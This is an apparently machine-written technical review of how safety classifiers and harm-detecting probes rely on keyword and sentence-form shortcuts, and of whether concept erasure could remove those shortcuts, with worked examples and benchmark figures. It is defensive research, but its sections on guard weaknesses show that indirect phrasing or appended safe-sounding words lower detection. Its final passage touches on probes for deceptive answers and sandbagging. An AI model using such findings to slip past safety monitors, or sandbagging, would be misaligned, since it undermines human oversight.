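# Erasing keyword shortcuts from safety classifiers while keeping their grasp of harm

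## Safety classifiers, keyword shortcuts and concept erasure

A safety classifier, or guard, is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. Companies use guards to check a user's prompt before a chatbot or other language model answers it, and often to check the answer before the user sees it. Many guards react more to particular words than to what a text means, so they may treat a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen program as a question about murder.

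Concept erasure methods remove information about a chosen property, such as a person's gender, from the numbers a neural network computes about its input. Researchers developed them mainly to make models fairer and to find out which properties a network uses. These methods might also stop a safety classifier from depending on alarming words while leaving its recognition of harm intact. Nobody appears to have published a test of this, so the evidence has to come from related work on safety classifiers and on erasure.

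### What a guard does

Most guards are language models that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to output a verdict. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes one made from Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, using 86,759 examples. Given a prompt and a response, the guard judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. In a simulated chat service, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards, from 79.8% to 2.4%. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, covers guards of this kind that vary widely in scale, including models with 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters and training sets of 14,000 to 2.8 million examples.

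The other common form of guard is a probe for harm, which needs no second language model. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text from a language model's representations of it. As the model processes text, each layer computes a long vector of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), and that vector is the text's representation at that layer.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, uses a simple method to classify prompts as harmful. It averages the representations of a prompt's last eight tokens at one layer into a single vector *x*, which has between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers depending on the model. It rescales each number so that none dominates merely by being large, then fits a logistic regression on labelled prompts to learn the weights *w* and the offset *b*. A prompt is classified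 as harmful if its score, *w · x + b*, is above zero.

Probes are attractive because they add little computation. The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) run while a model generates its answer, using representations the model has already computed. Those in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) have less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model they are attached to.

### How a word becomes a shortcut

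The question "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless, since it asks how to stop a running program. But if a safety classifier's training set contains 50 prompts with the word "kill" and 45 of them are harmful, the classifier can get 90% of them right by treating the word as a sign of harm, without understanding what the prompts ask for. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) measures this imbalance by dividing the difference between the harmful and harmless counts by their sum. Here that gives (45 − 5) / 50 = 0.8, where 0 is an even split and 1 means the word appears only in harmful prompts or only in harmless ones.

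The word has then become a lexical shortcut, which is a word or phrase that predicted the label in the training data and that the classifier uses in place of harm semantics. Harm semantics are the intent and content that make a text harmful, whatever words express them.

The usual training objective does little to discourage keyword shortcuts. Fine-tuned guards mostly learn to predict a single verdict token. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reconstructed* that a model can satisfy this objective using any feature that separates the two classes in the training data, including a shortcut. The objective does not require the model to account for the rest of the text.

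Shortcuts can also involve ordinary words and punctuation. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found that the five items most strongly tied to the harmless label in WildGuard's training data were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". The harmless examples tended to be questions and the harmful ones commands, so a guard could do well by relying on grammar.

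A guard with such shortcuts flags the harmless Python question and misses a harmful request that avoids the alarming words or is phrased as a polite question. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a guard flags, and recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags. Real guards show keyword bias. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for guards that handle several media, reported over-sensitivity to superficial wording as recently as October 2026.

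### Test sets that pull words and meaning apart

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can still score well on ordinary test data, because the same words go with the same labels as in training. A better test uses matched pairs of texts that share topic and wording but differ in intent, or share intent but differ in wording. Three test sets recur in the research on guards, and only one consists largely of such pairs.

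Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless prompts for *XSTest*, many containing alarming words, and edited them as little as possible to make 200 harmful ones. For example, "kill a Python process" is paired with "kill a person". They wanted to identify chat models that refuse harmless requests, a fault they attributed to "lexical overfitting". Researchers who study guard models have since used the set too.

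*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is much larger and noisier. Cui and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that still sound alarming, then kept those that a panel of three other models voted safe. The benchmark has 80,000 harmless prompts, including a hard subset of roughly a thousand, plus about 600 toxic prompts for comparison. In a check against known labels, the panel passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that this would leave about 2% of the harmless set mislabelled.

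NotInject tests a different kind of guard, one that detects prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in a model's input to take control of it. Li and Liu (2024) introduced it in *InjecGuard* as a set of 339 harmless inputs, each containing one, two or three words typical of such attacks (113 inputs for each count). One example asks whether a warning in some code can be "ignored". Because every input is harmless, a guard that never flags anything gets a perfect score, so NotInject needs to be paired with a set of real attacks.

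### Erasing a concept from a representation

Concept erasure changes representations so that classifiers can no longer predict a chosen property from them. Real representations have thousands of coordinates, but we can illustrate the idea with two. The horizontal coordinate records whether a text contains "kill", and the vertical one records whether the text is harmful.

| | Without "kill" (horizontal 0) | With "kill" (horizontal 1) |
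|---|---|---|
| Harmful (vertical 1) | How do I make someone stop breathing? | How do I kill a person? |
| Harmless (vertical 0) | How do I boil an egg? | How do I kill a Python process? |

Deleting the horizontal coordinate moves each text in the right-hand column onto its left-hand neighbour. This is the ideal result, because no probe can then distinguish the Python question from the egg question, while a probe for harm works exactly as well as before.

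How complete an erasure is depends on which classifiers are considered. A linear probe separates the classes with a single flat boundary (a straight line in two dimensions). *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe as first passing the representation through another function, which lets it draw a curved boundary.

Linear guardedness means that no linear classifier can predict the erased property better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a provably effective linear eraser and showed that this condition holds exactly when every class has the same average representation.

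Equal averages can hide a lot, though. Suppose the horizontal coordinate put half of the "kill" texts at −1, the other half at +1, and all remaining texts at 0. Both groups average 0, so the word is linearly guarded, and yet the rule "anything far from 0" finds it every time. (The comparison with a constant guess is about training loss. With equally many texts in each group, a cut at 0.5 would still sort three in four correctly, but a linear probe trained in the usual way settles on the constant guess.)

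Nonlinear guardedness is stricter, requiring that no classifier of any kind can predict the property better than chance. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, pursue it by making the representation statistically independent of the property. Replacing every representation with the same vector would also achieve independence, but it would discard all other information. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, therefore also require the erased representation to retain as much information about the original as any representation independent of the property can.

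Nobody can try every possible classifier, so researchers train a new probe on the erased representations and measure leakage, which is how far above chance the probe still predicts the erased property. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) computes leakage as the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. If 60% of the test texts contain "kill" and the probe classifies 75% of all the test texts correctly, leakage is 15 percentage points.

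Control accuracy measures how well probes can still predict the properties that erasure should preserve. For keyword erasure in a guard, harm is the obvious control. Avitan and colleagues describe both numbers as measurements under a fixed procedure. A different probe might recover more, and erasure might have damaged a property that nobody tested.

Leakage is also hard to interpret when the erased property and the preserved one are correlated. If nine in ten "kill" texts are harmful, a probe can predict the word from the harm alone, even in a representation with no other trace of the word. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) deals with this by fitting a separate probe within each class of the task. For a guard, that would mean testing whether "kill" is still detectable among harmful texts, and separately among harmless ones.

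### Removal, disuse and recognition

Someone who reports that keyword erasure worked on a guard could mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

- Removal: the information about the word is gone from the representation. Leakage measures this.
- Disuse: the guard's verdict no longer depends on the word. One checks by changing the word while holding the meaning fixed and comparing the verdicts.
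- Recognition: the guard still catches harm. Recall measures this, with the false positive rate beside it, since a guard that flags everything has perfect recall.

Studies of erasure methods mostly measure whether a concept has been removed, with controls such as a person's profession. Work on safety classifiers mostly tests whether they rely on keywords and whether they recognize harm, usually without erasing anything.

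*LEACE* argues that a model cannot use a property if no classifier in some family can predict that property from the representation the model works from, provided the family is expressive enough relative to the model. If the guard is a linear probe, linear guardedness is enough, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the property. A fine-tuned guard still has many nonlinear layers after the point of erasure, and those could pick up the "far from 0" pattern. They could also recover the word from other token positions if the eraser edited only one.

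A guard can ignore a keyword without erasing it from the representation. Tsatsos points out that a linear probe responds only to the part of a representation that lies along its weight vector, so movement at right angles to that vector leaves the score unchanged. In the picture, a guard that uses only the vertical coordinate ignores "kill", although other probes can still detect the word from the horizontal coordinate. This would be enough for the programmer with the frozen program, which suggests that a guard may not need full removal.

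The claim that the classifier still recognizes harm is the most at risk, because the keywords are often real evidence of it. Tasawong and colleagues reduced WildGuard's reliance on harm-associated words by estimating their effect on the verdict and subtracting it. False alarms fell, but at the strongest setting average recall over six test sets dropped by about seven points, because the words had been helping the model catch real harm.

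Erasure faces a more severe version of the same difficulty. Simai and colleagues note that when the property to erase is statistically entangled with the content to keep, it is impossible to erase one perfectly and preserve the other perfectly. Suppose nine in ten "kill" texts are harmful and only one in ten of the others. In the picture, the average "kill" text is then at (1, 0.9) and the average other text at (0, 0.1), so the two groups differ in harm as well as in the word. To make the averages equal, a linear eraser has to collapse the direction between them, which leaves only the vertical coordinate minus 0.8 times the horizontal one. On that scale, "How do I kill a person?" scores 0.2 and the egg question scores 0, whereas they were a full point apart on the vertical coordinate.

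## Keyword bias in prompt guards

Tasawong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on which words sway a guard, in a study presented at a workshop on language model security in August 2025. They tested six guards with seven to nine billion parameters on six sets of labelled prompts, and focused the word-level experiments on WildGuard and on NemoGuard, an eight-billion-parameter guard from Nvidia. They studied only prompts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines a different shortcut, refusal phrases, in guards that judge responses.

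### Finding the suspect words

To find candidate shortcuts, Tasawong and colleagues scored the words in each guard's training data by local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(*w*, *y*) = *p*(*w*, *y*) · log( *p*(*y*|*w*) / *p*(*y*) )

Here *p*(*w*, *y*) is how often the word *w* and the label *y* occur together, *p*(*y*|*w*) is the share of the word's occurrences that carry the label, and *p*(*y*) is the label's overall share. The logarithm is positive when the label is more common with the word than it is overall. The factor *p*(*w*, *y*) gives more weight to common combinations.

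Suppose the training prompts contain 10,000 words, half of them in harmful prompts, and "write" occurs 200 times, 160 of those in harmful prompts. Then *p*(*w*, *y*) is 0.016, *p*(*y*|*w*) is 0.8 and *p*(*y*) is 0.5, so the LMI with the harmful label is 0.016 × ln(1.6), or about 0.0075. If "strangle" occurs five times, always in harmful prompts, its LMI is 0.0005 × ln(2), or about 0.00035. The imbalance measure from Islam and Surdeanu is higher for "strangle" (1 against 0.6), but LMI is about twenty times higher for "write".

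This preference for common words shapes the lists. The question words already mentioned are associated with the harmless label. WildGuard's list for the harmful label includes "Write", "Generate" and "Create", and even "that", "the" and "to". It also has some topical words such as "controversial", but much of what the study calls keyword bias concerns whether a sentence is a question or a command. This is a different fault from flagging a prompt because it contains "kill", and an eraser aimed at alarming topics would leave it in place. *DBR* (2025) applies the same formula to language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and runs into a related problem. Some top-ranked words carry no useful information about the label, so the method discards any word in the top ten for both labels.

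The split between questions and commands probably comes from how WildGuard's developers made their data. Rao and colleagues generated harmful prompts with one pipeline and separately had GPT-4 follow XSTest's categories to write harmless prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. XSTest's harmless prompts are mostly questions, and GPT-4's imitations may well be too.

### Adding words to a prompt

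In one experiment, Tasawong and colleagues drew between 1 and 100 words from the 100 most associated with harm, strung them together and gave the result to two guards. They reasoned that such a string contains no request, so any flag is a false alarm. Both guards generally flagged more strings as the number of words grew, and they flagged fewer strings of random vocabulary words.

A flag may not always be a mistake here. A guard has to label the input harmful or harmless, with no option for gibberish, and a person shown a jumble of sinister words might also lean towards "harmful".

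Tasawong and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, appending up to 100 safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench. Misses rose gradually, to 135 for NemoGuard and 20 for WildGuard. The two guards' recall on the unaltered prompts, 94.2% and 99.2%, implies that they already missed about 40 and 5. The added words therefore caused roughly 95 more misses for NemoGuard (14% of the set) and about 15 more for WildGuard (2%). The effect on WildGuard is small given how much text was added, since a hundred words can easily be longer than the request they follow.

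Adding many words to a prompt may also change its meaning. A request that ends in dozens of question words is partly noise, and a guard could reasonably become less sure of the intent. Neither experiment holds meaning fixed, so neither can cleanly separate a keyword shortcut from a response to the changed meaning.

Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to several guards gradually, from left to right, and tracked the predicted probability of harm. In their main example, an XSTest prompt, the phrase about credit card details largely determined the verdict of guards that predict a verdict token. Moving that phrase elsewhere in the prompt could reverse the decision.

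Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness and had language models and people check that the intent stayed the same. WildGuard flagged 54% of the indirect versions and 99% of the blunt ones. Bluntness therefore affected WildGuard far more than the appended words did. But bluntness depends on how the whole request is phrased, so a list of a hundred words may capture little of it.

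### When test prompts use different words

Tasawong and colleagues also argue that guards do badly on prompts whose keyword proportions differ from those in training. In WildGuard's harmless training prompts, safe-associated words make up 33.0% of the text on average and harm-associated words 16.5%. In OR-Bench's harmless prompts, these proportions are nearly reversed, at 14.6% and 29.8%. WildGuard's precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, was 39.9% on OR-Bench, compared with 98.4% on XSTest, whose harmless prompts have close to the training proportions.

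Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a test set contains, so it is a poor way to compare sets. Counts of false alarms are better. The table gives these counts, calculated from the published recall and precision, for XSTest and for JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts written as commands. The word shares are for the harmless prompts and use each guard's own word lists.

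| Test set | Guard | Safe-associated words | Harm-associated words | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | WildGuard | 29.4% | 13.2% | 3 of 250 |
| XSTest | NemoGuard | 15.8% | 29.9% | 38 of 250 |
| JailbreakBench | WildGuard | 3.7% | 31.2% | 45 of 100 |
| JailbreakBench | NemoGuard | 25.2% | 5.0% | 26 of 100 |

On each test set, the guard with more of its harm-associated words in the harmless prompts raises more false alarms. This supports the keyword explanation fairly well, because both guards are tested on the same prompts.

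It is not conclusive, though. NemoGuard taken alone goes the wrong way, with a higher rate of false alarms on JailbreakBench, where its harm-associated words are rare. And WildGuard's excellent XSTest result has a more mundane explanation, which is that its developers modelled harmless training prompts on XSTest. (Low rates on that set are now common: Karne puts guards without extra fine-tuning at 0 to 4%.)

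XSTest's harmful prompts also show that WildGuard does more than count keywords. On average, 36.2% of their words are safe-associated and 13.5% are harm-associated, so by this measure they look about as safe as the harmless prompts. A classifier that only counted keywords would miss most of them, but WildGuard caught 183 of 200, so it has some grasp of harm semantics even if it also uses lexical shortcuts.

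### Subtracting the score of a shuffled prompt

Tasawong and colleagues corrected WildGuard without retraining it. They used a form of counterfactual inference, estimating what the guard would have output if it had seen only the shortcut and then correcting for that.

1. Run the guard on the prompt *X* to get a score *f*(*X*). This is a logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. In the simplified version here, a score above zero means "harmful".
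2. Shuffle the prompt's words and run the guard again. Shuffling is meant to destroy the meaning and keep the keywords, so this second score, *f*(*do*(*X*)), serves as the estimate of the shortcut's effect.
3. Multiply the second score by λ, a weight based on the proportion of keywords associated with one class, and by α, which sets the overall strength of the correction.
4. Subtract the result from the original score.

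In symbols:

*f*_CFI(*X*) = *f*(*X*) − α · λ · *f*(*do*(*X*))

In these invented examples, α is 1 and λ is 0.5. "Write a thriller about a bank robbery" scores 0.6, a false alarm, and its shuffled version scores 2.0. The corrected score is 0.6 − 0.5 × 2.0 = −0.4, so the guard now allows it. "Write a plan for a bank robbery" scores 3.0, and its shuffled version also scores 2.0, so its corrected score is 2.0 and it stays flagged. But a vaguer request for the same plan that originally scored 0.8 would fall to −0.2 after the same subtraction, and the guard would allow it.

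Something similar happened to the real guard. The table gives its average scores over the six test sets when Tasawong and colleagues discounted harm-associated words. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

| Strength α | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original guard) | 93.6% | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| 0.2 | 93.0% | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| 0.4 | 92.2% | 71.5% | 80.5% |
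| 0.6 | 90.9% | 72.7% | 80.8% |
| 0.8 | 89.1% | 73.9% | 80.8% |
| 1.0 | 86.3% | 75.0% | 80.2% |

Each step loses more recall per point of precision gained than the one before. The first step raises precision by 1.2 points and lowers recall by 0.6, while the last raises precision by 1.1 points and lowers recall by 2.8. Discounting the safe-associated words has the opposite effect, raising recall to 95.0% and lowering precision to 65.1% at full strength.

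Tasawong and colleagues compare their corrected guard with the original only at the original's default threshold of 0.5, the score a prompt needs before the guard flags it. Raising that threshold would also trade recall for precision, without any correction for keywords. To show that their correction targets keywords in particular, they would need to show that the corrected guard beats the original with its threshold raised to give the same recall. The correction improves F1 by at most 1.2 points, which isn't enough to establish that.

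### How much meaning survives shuffling

The correction depends on the second step. A shuffled prompt such as "robbery plan a write bank a for" is fairly easy to understand. If shuffled prompts still convey their topic, the subtraction removes some harm semantics along with the shortcut, and the lost recall would not measure how much the guard had relied on keywords.

Some older evidence suggests that models can often classify shuffled text correctly. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers built on BERT, a 2018 language model, by shuffling the words of one sentence in each test example. On five of six yes-or-no tasks, 75% to 90% of the originally correct predictions stayed the same. Pham and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers were shallow. But the result is ambiguous, because a prediction can also survive when the words alone are enough to determine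 the answer. In a sentiment task, for example, a film review containing "thrilling" is probably positive whatever the word order.

Shuffling does disrupt more recent models considerably. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how similarly different models represent the same sentences. The similarity was 0.47 with intact sentences, 0.44 when one model was given a paraphrase, and 0.22 when that model was given the words in scrambled order. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched nearly as well as intact ones, and the drop appeared in deeper layers. Scrambling therefore removes much of what the models share about a sentence but leaves a good deal. Similarly, *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) found that models often explained a scrambled expression correctly even when they could not restore its order. Neither paper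 tests a guard, so it is still unknown how much harm semantics remains in WildGuard's shuffled prompts.

*Counterfactual Inference for Text Classification Debiasing* (Qian, Feng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method that Tasawong and colleagues adapted. It used masking instead of shuffling, hiding the words that carry a document's main content, about 62% of the text on average, and running the classifier on the rest. It also tuned the strength of the subtraction on validation data. Masking would hide "bank" and "robbery", which shuffling leaves visible. In a guard, however, the masking software might well treat "kill" as main content and hide it too, so the shortcut would be missing from the estimate meant to measure it.

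The formula also limits what the correction can do for two prompts that contain exactly the same words in a different order, when only one is harmful. Their shuffled versions have the same average score, so the correction subtracts the same amount from both. This can move both scores relative to the threshold, but it leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the guard gets no better at telling the prompts apart. Tasawong and colleagues accept that their correction does not promote semantic understanding, and they recommend dealing with shortcuts during training.

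### Keeping the useful part of a word cue

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied a more selective version of the subtraction to toxic tweets in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*. They point out that a word cue can be both useful and misleading. In their training data, 76% of the tweets containing "black" were toxic, as were about 95% of those containing some swear words. They trained a classifier with separate branches for the sentence, the suspect words alone, and the words combined with their context. At test time they subtracted only the contribution of the words alone.

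With RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT, the false positive rate on tweets containing inoffensive terms for minority groups fell from 8.4% to about 2.9%, while overall accuracy stayed at 94%. A competing method that discarded the word branch lost about two points of accuracy.

However, F1 on the tweets with those minority terms fell from 90.1% to 85.9%. Since false alarms went down, the classifier must have missed more toxic tweets. Only 602 of the nearly 13,000 test tweets contain these terms, so the drop barely affects overall accuracy.

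None of these corrections changes what the network computes for a given text at test time. Tasawong and colleagues corrected only WildGuard's final score, so a probe could read keywords from its representations just as well afterwards. Their experiment therefore does not test removal. It measures recognition, and it tests disuse only indirectly, because they did not check whether changing a keyword but not the meaning changed the verdict.

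*Models Know Their Shortcuts* (2026) describes a method that intervenes on representations. It finds suspect words by tracing which ones most affect the prediction, then trains a small add-on module to keep the representation consistent regardless of individual words. The method improved results on toxicity detection and other tasks when the test data differed from the training data.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) had less success with a related attempt on classifiers for malicious prompts. The shortcut there was the style of the dataset a prompt came from, which was easy to detect in every representation tested. Removing the directions that identify the dataset improved results on some unseen datasets and worsened them on others, without shrinking the overall performance gap. Those directions also overlapped with the direction the classifier used to judge safety: 9.2% of the length of its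 weight vector lay along them, compared with 0.4% for random directions.

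## Probes that detect harmful requests

Probes for harm are the simplest guards to apply concept erasure to, because they work directly on a model's representations. They are also prone to shortcuts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that probes with almost perfect scores on familiar data failed badly on new data, and argued that the probes had learned trigger words and sentence patterns instead of harmful meaning.

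### Near-perfect scores that did not carry over

Wang and colleagues trained linear probes on a model's last-layer representation of each prompt's last token. Each training set combined one harmless dataset with one harmful dataset. The probes were over 98% accurate on unseen prompts from the same two datasets.

They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. In the examples below, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

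| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them equals recall. Across all 14 combinations of model and training set, the best recall was 30.5% on HarmBench and 43.4% on AdvBench.

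Recall near zero is much worse than guessing, which would catch about half of the requests. Grammar may explain this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", so a probe could learn to treat questions as harmful. It would then miss AdvBench's harmful requests, which are also instructions. In WildGuard's training data, the association between questions and harm was reversed. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their follow-up experiments show that sentence form matters a great deal.

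### Harmless requests in a harmful form

The first follow-up used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that counts how often each word or short phrase occurs in each class and picks the class that makes the prompt's words more probable. It was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, and usually above 95%, so words were enough to tell these datasets apart. This does not prove that the probes used the words, since two classifiers can reach the same answers in different ways.

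In a second, more direct follow-up, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites as harmful, an accuracy of 8% to 37%.

Finally, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites, changing the sentence form and keeping the innocent content. Most of the false alarms disappeared. These are the shares flagged when the original prompts came from AdvBench:

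| Model | Harmless rewrites in the original form | The same rewrites, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% |

This is good evidence that sentence form drove the false alarms, but Wang and colleagues did not run the control of paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way. Probes that treated anything in GPT-4o's paraphrasing style as harmless would produce the same recovery while missing real harm. The rewrites are also an imperfect test of form alone. GPT-4o was instructed to use similar-sounding replacements, such as laundering clothes instead of money, so some alarming words may have survived.

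Wang and colleagues ran the probes on XSTest's harmless prompts to test whether they react to trigger words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts. Alarming words are the obvious explanation, but most of these prompts are also questions, and a probe trained on harmful questions might flag other questions whatever words they contain.

### What a probe learns and what a representation contains

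A probe can fail in these ways even if the representation contains the meaning of the requests. When it is trained on one harmless and one harmful dataset, it can predict the label from anything that distinguishes the datasets, so it never needs to use meaning.

An example shows how this produces both kinds of error. Suppose each prompt is a point whose horizontal coordinate measures the style of the dataset and whose vertical coordinate measures harm. All the harmless training prompts sit at (0, 0) and all the harmful ones at (3, 1), because style moves the representation three times as far as harm does. A linear classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from both groups computes 3 × style + harm and flags any prompt that scores above 5.

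A harmful request in the harmless style is at (0, 1) and scores 1, so the probe misses it. A harmless request in the harmful style is at (3, 0) and scores 9, so the probe flags it. The vertical coordinate alone separates harmful from harmless requests in every case, but the probe gives most of its weight to the horizontal coordinate, which tracks style.

Real datasets are easy to tell apart in this way. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a classifier using the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified a prompt's dataset 89% of the time. The paper also trained probes for malicious prompts on many datasets at once, holding out one whole dataset each time for testing. Its Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, and wrongly flagged 0.4% of Dolly. Wang and colleagues' best probe at the same layer of the same model caught 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench, and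 wrongly flagged 14.0% of Dolly. The two studies differ in other ways, but more varied training data probably accounts for much of the improvement.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each prompt was harmful. The models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, including on the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts on which the probes had failed. The researchers concluded that the models could recognise harm but the probes had not made use of this ability.

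That is only partly persuasive, because these datasets are fairly easy and asking a question adds text that may lead the model to work out something it would not otherwise have represented. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, found that such text does change what a probe can read. They added a short instruction to classify the input, then probed the representation at the end of that instruction. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

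On datasets left out of training, the instruction raised average AUC by 0.038 for a Llama model and 0.032 for a Gemma model. It changed little for a Qwen model that already scored near the maximum. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as naming "malicious" and "benign". So whether a representation contains a usable harm signal depends partly on where one reads it and what the model is asked to do. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect true harmfulness.

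Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, used matched pairs to separate the probe's failings from the representation's more cleanly. One half of each pair asks for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work on the same topic. Probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had an AUC of 0.996 to 0.999 on ordinary test data and only 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. At thresholds chosen on the original data, they flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless halves. (They flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so the high rates that Wang and colleagues found there are not universal.)

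When Schwarz trained new probes on some of the pairs and tested them on others, AUC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 in the three models tried, so the information was already present in the models. But a classifier using only word counts, trained on the same pairs, reached 0.955. The pairs were matched by topic, but their wording still contained plenty of clues, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the new probes' success came from anything beyond wording.

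### Probes against a word-only classifier

Tsatsos compared probes with word-only classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. He mainly tested whether a probe trained on a base model (one trained to predict text but not yet to chat) still works on models later built from it. He trained probes on four base models using XSTest and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on another system's written-out reasoning.

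To limit the influence of keywords on the evaluation, Tsatsos merged XSTest's 18 prompt types into eight groups, keeping harmless prompts with the harmful prompts written to match them. He trained a probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, rotating through all eight. A probe tested on the "kill" prompts had therefore been trained on none of them, harmless or harmful.

The word-only baseline used the same groups and the same kind of linear classifier as the probe. It represented each prompt by how often each vocabulary word occurred, giving less weight to words found in most prompts. Logistic regression then learned a coefficient for each word. Tsatsos also tried adding pairs of adjacent words, using prompt length alone, and replacing words with sequences of three to five characters. The character version performed best, with an AUC of 0.728 against 0.679 for single words, so he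 used it as the baseline for judging the probe.

For a second test, he trained the probes and the text classifier on all of XSTest and ran them on OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts and its toxic prompts. The last column gives the share of those harmless prompts that each probe flagged at its default threshold.

| Classifier | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
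| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | not reported |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

On XSTest, every probe beat the text classifier in every group. On OR-Bench, the lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.11 for the three smaller models but stayed at 0.20 for the largest. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so they were reacting to something about prompts that sound harmful rather than flagging everything unfamiliar. OR-Bench's labelling errors probably explain little of this, unless they are concentrated in the hard subset.

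The thresholds transferred between datasets even less well than the rankings did. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts.

A word-count classifier is also a fairly weak baseline. With only 450 training prompts, it cannot learn that "strangle" resembles "kill", or that people, unlike computer processes, can be hurt. A language model's representations already contain this information from training on vast amounts of text. A probe could therefore outperform the classifier by using richer information about individual words, without taking account of how they fit together. A classifier that averaged pretrained word vectors, ignoring word order, would be a stronger baseline.

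Keeping whole groups of prompts out of training matters too. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) also trained probes on XSTest but did not keep prompts of the same type together when splitting the data. Their AUC in English was 0.997, well above any of Tsatsos's results, though they used different models. When they translated the prompts into Amharic and applied the English-trained probe, AUC fell to 0.561. A probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca still scored 0.977 in Amharic, another case of easy data making a weak harm signal look strong.

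Tsatsos found that the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one rotated by 17° to 35° in successor models, but the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Rotation may affect an eraser more. If a word's direction rotates by 30° and the eraser still deletes the old direction, half of the word's original separation remains (sin 30° = 0.5). Tsatsos did not track individual words, but directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by comparable amounts in the reasoning models. Anyone who fits an eraser to one model should probably refit it for the next.

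### Restricting a probe to fewer directions

If probes fail because they rely on the wrong directions, limiting the directions available to them might help. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on probes that detect deceptive answers in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained the probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task) and false reports about insider trading.

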